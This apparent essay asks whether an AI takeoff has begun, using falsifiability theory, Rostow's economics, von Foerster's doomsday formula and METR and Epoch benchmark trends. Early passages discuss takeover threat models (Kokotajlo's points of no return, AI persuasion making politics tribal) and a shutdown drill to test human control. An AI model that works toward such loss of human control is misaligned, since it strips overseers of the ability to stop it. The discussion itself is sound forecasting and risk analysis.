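Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, gave an influential account of the other meaning in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He was thinking partly about career plans. A plan that takes ten years to produce results is no use if the chance to influence events disappears in five, even if AI systems take another decade to gain political control.

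Kokotajlo described three ways this could happen:

- A company has a superhuman AI that it has not released and nobody knows how to make safe. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Many weaker AIs are spreading through the economy and starting a slow takeoff. They improve faster than safety research does, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
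- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects can't take the risks seriously.

In the persuasion case, the point of no return arrives without any takeoff. A takeoff could also begin while governments were still able to stop it. Evidence that one has happened therefore doesn't establish the other.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might lose influence gradually, over years, and that the loss might already have begun. A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* thought this undermined the idea of a date. The commenter asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground, and said the answer depends on how strong a net is available. If a net can stop a one-kilogram ball only while its momentum is below 10 kg·m/s, it is too late about one second after the ball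 is dropped. With a net twice as strong, it is too late after about two seconds. Similarly, the commenter argued, a pessimist could say that humanity lost some of its chance when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on who is trying to intervene, but said he had always meant it relative to a particular "we" and the influence that group has now. The group reaches the point when it loses most of that influence. This answers the objection about the ancient Greeks, but it complicates the claim that "we are past it". If people measure from the influence they have today, the point of no return is always ahead of them, so anyone who claims to have passed it has to name an earlier date to measure from.

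In November 2026, Mowshowitz listed six events that people try to forecast: the arrival of an AI with particular capabilities, some impact on the physical world, the point of no return, AI taking over AI research without human involvement, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. He expected people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still found it useful to speak of a point. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that humanity would pass that point during 2027, and that laboratories or governments could still slow AI down by acting together. So more than a year after Altman's essay, Mowshowitz still placed the point of no return in the future, even though he was very worried about AI.

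Testing such a claim means asking whether a pause, a law or a treaty could still change the course of AI development. The answer depends on who would act and what they would be trying to change. In 1993, Vinge thought no law could prevent superhuman intelligence, because the competitive advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he also thought people could set the initial conditions and make the outcome less harmful. Altman's essay similarly suggests that people can still affect how the takeoff goes, since it ends with advice on making superintelligence safe and sharing it widely.

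We can't observe the late 2020s both with and without a treaty, but a lasting pause would refute the claim that a pause had become impossible. A failed attempt would prove much less, because a better-designed treaty, or the same treaty after a frightening accident, might have worked.

Political will makes the question even harder. The essay behind *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could theoretically turn AI systems off but have too little geopolitical will left to do it. A commenter objected that will comes and goes, so its absence today can't mark a point of no return. This seems right. Kokotajlo himself evidently thinks it is worth trying to create the will. On a Lawfare podcast, he set out *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy plan for delaying superintelligence, and explained why he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers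 were to adopt it.

The apparent horizon suggests a more practical approach, measuring something about the present. For example, a government could order a company to shut down every copy of its most capable model as a drill, and inspectors could time how long it took. If the company couldn't do it, that would be strong evidence that people had lost at least one important form of control. If it could, people would still have that control on the day of the drill, although they might lose it later.

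### "Event horizon" as a metaphor for commitment

Altman may have been using a figure of speech, meaning only that companies, investors and governments were so committed to building superintelligence that they would not turn back. His remark that the least likely part of the work was already done supports this reading.

That is a reasonable way to read a blog post, but it leaves a much weaker claim. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) explains that no force can save someone who has crossed the horizon from the final collapse. A commitment, however, lasts only as long as people keep to it. Germany, for example, spent decades building and running nuclear power stations, then closed the last of them in 2023. Read this way, Altman's claim is a forecast that the people who could stop the development of superintelligence will choose not to. It would be easy to check if it came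 with a date and a probability, such as a 90% chance that no government halts the training of more capable models before 2030.

That forecast could be correct without any takeoff, because companies could be completely committed to AI that improves steadily and never speeds up its own development. The commitment reading makes "past the event horizon" easier to defend, but the second half of Altman's sentence, "the takeoff has started", needs separate evidence.

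Repeating the claim may also help make it true. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has described how the mere prospect of a singularity leads people to treat whatever lies beyond the "imagined event horizon" as unknowable and to see haste as a virtue. Officials who believe that nobody can stop AI have little reason to negotiate a treaty, and if they never try, the lack of a treaty will be poor evidence that one was impossible.

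## How a takeoff claim becomes unfalsifiable

"The takeoff has started" is a claim about the present, so some current observation should be able to show it is wrong. If none could, the AI news that supporters cite isn't evidence for it either. The philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos described how people make a claim immune to evidence, often without meaning to.

### Popper and Lakatos

In *Science*, the text of a 1953 lecture, Popper (1962) recalls Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. Popper described to Adler a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case had presumably made Adler's experience thousand-and-one-fold.

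Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's theory fitted both men, so neither man's behaviour supported it.

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the Sun should look slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to rule something out, and that a confirmation counts only if the test could have refuted the theory. People also have to agree beforehand which observations would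 refute it.

Popper described two ways to avoid refutation. One is to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail, as soothsayers do. The other is to start with a testable prediction and, when it fails, reinterpret the theory or the evidence until the two agree. Popper accused Marx's followers of doing the second.

In the BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that good scientists also protect their theories. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept the law of gravity and checked whether the atmosphere had distorted their observations, or supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on the one they could see. Lakatos called the laws they refused to give up the "hard core" of their research programme, and called the assumptions they were willing to change its "protective belt".

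Lakatos judged changes to a theory by whether they lead to new predictions. An astronomer who proposes an unknown planet can calculate where it should be, and others can point a telescope there. Astronomers found Neptune this way in 1846. Lakatos called a research programme degenerating when people change the theory only to fit what has already happened.

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will double the pace of AI research by the end of 2027, and it doesn't. The forecaster might say that a chip shortage delayed the effect, which will appear within a year of certain new data centres opening. That explanation can be tested, because the effect might not appear by then. If the forecaster says only that the takeoff is gentler than expected, there is no new prediction to check.

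### Vague, not yet tested or unfalsifiable

A vague claim, such as Altman's "We're now, like, in the singularity", has several possible meanings, so people can't agree on what would count against it. The remedy is to ask the speaker what they mean.

A claim can be clear before anyone has tested it. According to Lakatos, people had to wait 72 years to find out whether Edmond Halley was right about the return of his comet. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, that will count against him but won't refute him, because he gave that outcome a 40% chance. He also said in advance what he would conclude from it.

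A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. "The takeoff has begun, and its effects will appear when the world is ready" is unfalsifiable if the speaker takes any lack of effects to mean that the world isn't ready.

Vague claims become unfalsifiable when their defenders switch to a new meaning each time the evidence goes against the old one. The fault lies in how people defend the claim, since someone else could make it in the same words and say exactly what would make them give it up. Lakatos similarly noted that Popper's criterion separates scientific from unscientific methods rather than theories.

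An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly, but that their clinical observations couldn't confirm their theories.

### Six faults in the public claims

The executives' claims have gaps that would let a determined defender explain away almost any evidence, though none of them has said his mind can't be changed.

A takeoff claim can become unfalsifiable when it doesn't state what quantity is accelerating. Altman wrote, "The rate of technological progress will keep accelerating", and Clark told his audience in Bangkok to expect the same of "science as a whole". Neither said whether to count discoveries, patents, new medicines or something else, and these could move in different directions. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, a post on an education blog, Bauschard (2026) cites several results from six days in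 November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a physicist's work with AI on quantum gravity. Bauschard says that the argument "does not need every claim to hold" because it rests on "a pattern". Bauschard identifies the results nobody had checked, but doesn't say how many could fail before the pattern disappeared.

A claim that AI progress is "faster" becomes unfalsifiable when it names no baseline, because the person making it can pick whichever comparison supports it. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year until 2023 and by 20 points a year from 2024 to 2026. Progress in 2026 would be twice as fast as in 2023 but no faster than in 2025.

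Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true at every point on an exponential curve. If ability doubles every year, next year's gain is twice last year's, whether the year is 1990 or 2026. The steep view ahead therefore can't show that anything special began in 2025. Clark did better by contrasting the coming speed-up with half a century of falling research productivity, but he gave no figure that would show the decline had ended.

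If a claim has no deadline, supporters can count every advance in its favour and never have to count a delay against it. Clark, for example, expects science to speed up "in the coming years". Altman did name a year when he wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots" able to do tasks in the real world, but the word "may" means the statement will remain true even if no such robots arrive. His forecast of novel insights in 2026 was riskier.

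**Even a calm reaction to AI can be counted as evidence of takeoff.** Altman found AI so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He expected living through the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable", because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". A supporter can therefore cite people's astonishment at AI as evidence, but can also explain their indifference as how the singularity goes. Adler's explanations of the murderer and the rescuer have the same problem. Altman also wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways but probably will be in other very important ways, which would fit almost any decade.

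Altman's point about how quickly people adapt is reasonable, and a takeoff inside AI companies could take years to affect ordinary life. A calm world therefore doesn't refute his claim, but it doesn't support it either, because continued progress without a takeoff would also leave the world calm.

**The claim shifts between helping and replacing.** In his lecture, Clark recalled warning for years that AI systems might one day "gain the ability to build themselves". He then said, "Well, the moment has arrived", but went on to claim only that AI "is contributing to its own development". That is a much weaker claim than saying AI can build itself, and engineers have used computers to help design better computers for decades.

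Bauschard likewise says that the word "singularity" always referred to a loop in which AI produces knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. One of the post's examples is OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25, down from about 2.37. AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), but the exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as the matrices become extremely large. Lowering it doesn't by itself make any model cheaper to train.

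When a critic points out that people still run AI research, a speaker can retreat to the claim that AI merely helps, while the word "singularity" still suggests to other audiences that AI has taken over. Speakers could prevent this ambiguity by stating what share of the work people still do.

**Evidence that outsiders cannot see.** Clark said that the "concrete evidence" for the change in software development came from inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the company's count of its own code or see measures it chose not to publish. METR did get access, but its November 2026 assessment was published with redactions that covered most of the evidence it found most informative. Such a claim is still falsifiable because insiders could find that it is false, but everyone else has to trust people with a financial stake in the answer. A company could partly solve this by giving an outside auditor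 its measure and threshold in January and letting the auditor publish only "met" or "not met" in December.

### Blurred starts

If someone demands an exact start date, defenders of these claims can reasonably reply that gradual processes don't have sharp beginnings. Nobody doubts that the Industrial Revolution happened, even though historians disagree about the decade in which it began.

But even a blurred start falls within a limited period. Londoners may disagree about whether it is spring in early March, but not in December or May. If the trees were still bare in late May, everyone would agree that spring was late.

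The same approach works for the pace multiplier, which is how many times faster AI ability is improving than in a stated earlier period. A forecaster might say that a multiplier below 1.2 means no takeoff, one above 2 for a whole year means a takeoff has begun, and anything in between is unclear. The claim that a takeoff has begun is still falsifiable, because a multiplier of 1.1 would count against it. If a takeoff has no sharp start, a claim about it doesn't need a start date, but it still needs a quantity, a baseline and a deadline.

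Another possible defence comes from Lakatos, who urged leniency towards young research programmes because they may take decades to produce successful predictions. That is a good reason to keep studying how an intelligence explosion might work. But someone who says one has already begun is reporting an event, so it is reasonable to ask what they have observed.

### Denials that move the goal

Sceptics can protect their views in the same ways. Bauschard recalls the standard criticism that generative AI only remixes what people already know. This claim met Popper's standard of falsifiability, because it implied that AI would not supply the key ideas for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The mathematical results of 2026 refute it, unless "remixing" is defined so broadly that human mathematicians only remix too.

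A sceptic might now say that real intelligence means choosing which problems are worth solving. Changing the definition is sometimes reasonable. People once thought that playing excellent chess would require general intelligence, and they learned otherwise when a program played it that well but could do little else. The new definition is fair if the sceptic states it before AI meets it and says what they will conclude if AI does.

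According to Bauschard, Yudkowsky noted that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Anyone who accepted that sign in advance should now take it seriously. But it was a sign of AI's capability, and a proof alone can't show whether AI was improving faster than before or what caused the improvement.

The sceptical claim that "it's only continued progress" can also become unfalsifiable. A sceptic could call any speed-up, however large, fast but continued progress, or attribute it to bigger budgets. Sceptics therefore also need to name a pace that would change their minds. Altman's remark that wonders become routine is a fair criticism here. He describes people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. The question is reasonable, but people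 who ask only about the next achievement may never notice that their last prediction was wrong.

### Rostow's economic take-off

Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s. In *The Five Stages of Growth*, the economic historian W. W. Rostow (1960) divided the development of every society into five stages. He defined the third, the "take-off", as the interval when a society overcomes the old obstacles to steady growth and growth becomes its "normal condition". Ranis and Fei (1961) summarise his take-off as a period of two or three decades, after which growth is more or less automatic.

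Rostow gave criteria for a takeoff, which most of the AI executives have not done. Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes two of them. Productive investment had to rise from about 5% or less of national income to over 10%. The country also had to have, or quickly develop, political and social institutions that could keep growth going.

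An example shows why the investment rate might matter. Suppose it takes three dollars of factories, railways and machines to produce one extra dollar of output a year. Investing 5% of income then raises output by about 1.7% a year, and investing 10% raises it by about 3.3%. If the population grows by 1.5% a year, income per person barely rises at the 5% investment rate and grows by almost 2% a year at the 10% rate.

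Rostow also dated the take-offs. He put Britain's in the two decades after 1783, Japan's in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, and Russia's and Canada's in the quarter-century or so before 1914. He allowed some exceptions to the 5% figure, including Canada and Argentina, which had invested more than that before their take-offs because they needed expensive infrastructure such as railways.

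The economist Simon Kuznets wanted each of Rostow's stages to have testable characteristics shared by the countries in it. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), he complained that Rostow hadn't said how modern growth differs from older kinds. Kuznets's own list of the features of modern growth included a rising investment share, industrialisation, the growth of cities and sustained increases in output per person. If the investment share rises throughout modern growth, a rise can identify a distinct take-off stage only if it is unusually abrupt during that stage.

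Kuznets then examined the long-run statistics. Deaver reports that Kuznets found the evidence "not conclusive", but thought it didn't seem to support Rostow's account of a distinct take-off stage. Long records existed for only a few Western countries and Japan, seldom reached back to the start of the supposed take-off, and were least reliable for the earliest years, which mattered most. An AI company would have the same problem if it hadn't recorded how fast it worked before it started using AI tools.

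In his later essay *Development*, Rostow said that critics had given the investment rate too much weight, and that it was at least as much a result as a cause of growth in "leading sectors", the fast-growing industries that adopt new technology first. At a conference in Konstanz in 1960, the economist Robert Solow had asked him to state the rules of behaviour, parameters and initial conditions of a take-off. Rostow replied that in one sense "the problem may not be soluble", because growth also depends on politics and society. He named some conditions, including a minimum of infrastructure, but didn't say how much infrastructure that was.

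By Lakatos's standard, this reply weakened the theory. It moved the emphasis from a number that anyone could check to a process without a threshold, without adding a new prediction. But Rostow hadn't invented the idea of leading sectors to escape criticism, since *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1959) had already used it to explain why history falls into stages.

Some of his dates also changed. The 1960 book put Germany's take-off in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, while the later essay put its start in the second. The book also dated the start of India's and China's take-offs to the 1950s. When it appeared, China was in one of the worst famines in history, and sustained rapid growth began decades later in both countries. Rostow had nearly two centuries of hindsight when he dated Britain's take-off, but he had almost none for India and China, and neither do people who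 announce an AI takeoff today.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) forecast that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, so that the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together. A larger population might cooperate more effectively against natural dangers and improve its living conditions, and so grow faster. They therefore assumed that the growth *rate* rises with the population:

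$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and a₀ and k are constants. The authors solved this equation and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, which gave:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is roughly the number of years left until doomsday, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With about 66 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, then about 8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit before the end of 2026. With ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time and the population never becomes infinite. Mathematicians call a point where a formula's value becomes infinite a singularity.

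The formula fitted the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years from the estimates available in his time. The exact day was a joke, since the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek" and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

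The following figures are in billions of people. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, except for 2026.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than three decades the forecast looked accurate, even slightly too cautious. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

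The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total population did. According to the formula, the rate should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987 and 23% in 2022. Instead it peaked at about 2.2% in 1964 and fell to 0.9% by 2023. The feedback stopped strengthening within four years of publication, but the population was already so far above the curve that the curve took another three decades to catch up. Someone who checked only the total in 1987 would have concluded that the doomsday prediction was on track. AI benchmark scores could mislead people in the same way, by staying on a steep curve for some time after the feedback supposed to drive them had weakened.

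The formula failed because it relied on the assumption that better living conditions would make population grow ever faster. As countries became richer, more children survived, more women went to school, contraception spread, and parents chose to have smaller families. More people had produced more technology, and technology had supported more people, until population growth slowed. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this slowdown as the cancellation of a singularity. He suggests that AI might restart the loop, because it could turn money into researchers without anyone raising more children.

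The forecast was a much better claim than most of those about an AI takeoff because it gave a quantity, a curve and a date, and had a clear rival in the levelling-off model. A defender could still say that the condition in the subtitle, "if it grows as it has grown", was never met. That would save the arithmetic, but not the more interesting hypothesis that larger populations always grow faster.

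### How much a piece of news should count

Probability theory can measure how much an observation supports a claim. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI takeoff has begun and an 80% chance that AI is merely continuing to progress. Then you learn that models have improved again. You would have expected this news with 99% probability if a takeoff had begun, and with 95% if it hadn't.

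Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit what you knew before. A takeoff has begun in 200 of them, and models improve in 198 of those. Models also improve in 760 of the other 800. Learning that models have improved leaves 958 worlds, and a takeoff has begun in 198 of them. This raises the probability of a takeoff only from 20% to about 21%.

Suppose you learn instead that the pace of AI progress doubled within a year, which you considered 80% likely if there is a takeoff and 20% likely if there isn't. This happens in 160 of the 200 takeoff worlds and 160 of the 800 others, so the probability of a takeoff rises to 50%. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

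| Observation | Chance if takeoff has begun | Chance under continued progress | Probability of takeoff if observed | Probability of takeoff if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models improved again | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Pace doubled within a year | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

How much each observation changes the probability depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is only 1.04 for the improved models but 4 for the doubled pace. Even if each new model were independent evidence, it would take 34 of them to raise the probability from 20% to 50%. They aren't independent, because one steady trend could produce them all, so counting every release as a separate confirmation is much like Adler adding one more case to his thousandfold experience.

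The last column shows Popper's point in numbers. If a doubled pace raises the probability to 50%, the lack of one has to lower it, in this example to 6%, because the possible rises and falls must balance when weighted by their likelihood. The chance of seeing a doubling is 32%, and 32% of 50 plus 68% of 5.9 equals 20, the starting probability. So a supporter of the gentle singularity can't count both dramatic change and its absence as evidence for the claim.

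The result also depends heavily on what the rival hypothesis predicts. If AI companies had just tripled their spending on chips, you might expect a 60% chance of the pace doubling even without a takeoff. The same observation would then raise the probability of a takeoff only from 20% to 25%.

### What a testable claim must state

Here is an invented example of a claim that could fail: "During 2027, the best public model's score on a named index of benchmarks will rise at least twice as fast as it did, on average, in 2024 and 2025. If AI is merely making continued progress, it will rise less than 1.5 times as fast." It has five parts:

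- The *quantity* is the best public model's score on the index. Naming the index in advance stops anyone from choosing whichever benchmark rose the most.
- The *baseline* is the average yearly rise in 2024 and 2025.
- The *threshold* is twice that pace.
- The *date* is the end of 2027, after which supporters can no longer say that the speed-up is just about to arrive.
- The *rival's prediction* is a rise of less than 1.5 times the earlier pace. Ideally, someone who believes in continued progress would supply this number, since a supporter of the takeoff could make the rival look bad by setting it too low.

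A multiplier of 2.3 would support the takeoff claim, and one of 1.2 would count against it. At 1.7, both sides would have been wrong, and each would need to explain its error in a way that led to a new prediction for 2028.

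## Whether AI progress has sped up

Two groups have records of AI progress that go back far enough to show whether it has sped up. METR estimates time horizons, and the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Both trends became steeper in 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress has kept getting faster since then, as it should in a takeoff.

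### Three curves that start out alike

If a time horizon grows exponentially and doubles every 7 months, ten doublings take 70 months. Growth is faster than exponential if the doublings keep getting shorter, as in von Foerster's population formula. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one is 10% shorter, so the second takes 6.3 months, the third 5.67 months, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

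$$T_n = 7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots + 7(0.9)^{n-1} = 70\,(1 - 0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

Ten doublings now take about 46 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the curve becomes infinite after 70 months. No real time horizon can become infinite, so the trend has to break down before then, but the formula doesn't give the date.

An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. The table below shows an invented time horizon that starts at one hour and grows along either an exponential or an S-curve. Both curves have the same initial doubling time, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 64 hours.

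| Month | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 36 | 35 | 116 | 23 |
| 48 | 116 | 2,000 | 41 |
| 60 | 380 | 360,000 | 55 |

After two years the highest value is only 1.7 times the lowest. Real measurements often have a much wider margin of error. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a more than fourfold range. The S-curve is especially hard to rule out because even at its inflection point, its value is still half the exponential's.

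A trend can also have a kink, where growth switches from one exponential to a steeper one. With only a few noisy points on either side, such a trend looks much like a curve whose doubling time shrinks steadily.

### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

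METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. It then calculated the doubling time from several starting points.

| Models in the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

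The doubling time is more than six months or about three, depending on the start date. An analyst who picks the start date after seeing where the line bends will tend to exaggerate the bend. The choice of tasks also affects the result. A change of tasks cut the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though no newer models were added, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

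The evidence was weaker when Altman declared that the takeoff had started. In August 2025, two months after his essay, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was therefore about 50% faster than its historical rate. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger acceleration, with horizons reaching eight hours by then, but that hadn't happened.

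METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress at that rate is nearly twice as fast as the old seven-month trend, but no faster than the 89-day doubling time METR calculated in January. The small slowdown since January may not be real, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Still, the series looks more like a single speed-up in 2024 than like doubling times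 that keep shrinking.

These doubling times are less sensitive than the horizons to errors in how long people are estimated to need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with task length would, for instance if METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for that.

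In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that METR's tasks barely get harder for an AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. The easier range can't explain the next year's growth, when the best horizon rose from about one hour to about 12, doubling every 3.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

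### How a saturated test widens the error

The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model could do most of the tasks in the test. METR's collection contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, which leaves very few tasks hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its full collection and relied on estimates for the rest.

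Because the success curve is flat, a small change in success rate also changes the estimated horizon a lot. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, so its success rate falls by only 30 percentage points while the tasks become 14 times longer. On a curve of the same steepness, its 50% horizon would be about 30 hours if it had solved 60% of the 14-hour tasks, and about six and a half hours if it had solved 40%. With 19 tasks, a change of ten percentage points is a difference of about two tasks.

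METR tested an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Since May, when METR added the model to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Before the result came out, Todd had used other benchmarks to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, which would have been a big jump. Continuing the trend from Opus 4.6 would have put it at about 18 hours. The interval includes both figures, as well as 12 hours, which would have meant no progress.

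### Epoch AI's test for a change of slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index the researchers built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Taking the logarithm of the horizon turns exponential growth into a straight line, so a straight line means steady progress on all four measures.

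They selected the models in four ways to check whether the selection method had created the result. One data set included only models that beat every earlier score, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two recorded the best available score on each day. In one, the score stayed flat until the next record, and in the other, it followed a straight line between records. The straight lines guard against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

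They fitted eight curves to each data set, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. For one, they searched for a breakpoint and accepted it only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for the added complexity. For another, they fitted separate lines to reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024.

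A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even when it is only fitting noise. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that weren't used to fit it. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a block of days, changed which curve predicted best.

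Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump, and their scores were also rising two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

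This is better evidence than a line drawn through a chart by eye, because the steeper curves predicted successfully. But on individual measures, several curves that keep accelerating predicted about as well as the kink, so the shape of the speed-up remains uncertain. The three measures that sped up also aren't independent confirmations, since all of them depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

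The ECI has kept rising since. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. The best score thus rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing single models is crude, but progress didn't slow down after GPT-5, even though the earlier period included the one-off jump to reasoning models.

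### Other reasons the line could be steeper

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, has produced much of the improvement in reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this boost will fade. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount almost a hundredfold by shifting compute from other training. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. The essay predicted that doubling times would probably return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the prediction could still prove correct in 2027. Even a temporary boost has a lasting effect, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves horizons about ten times longer than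 two years of doubling every seven months.

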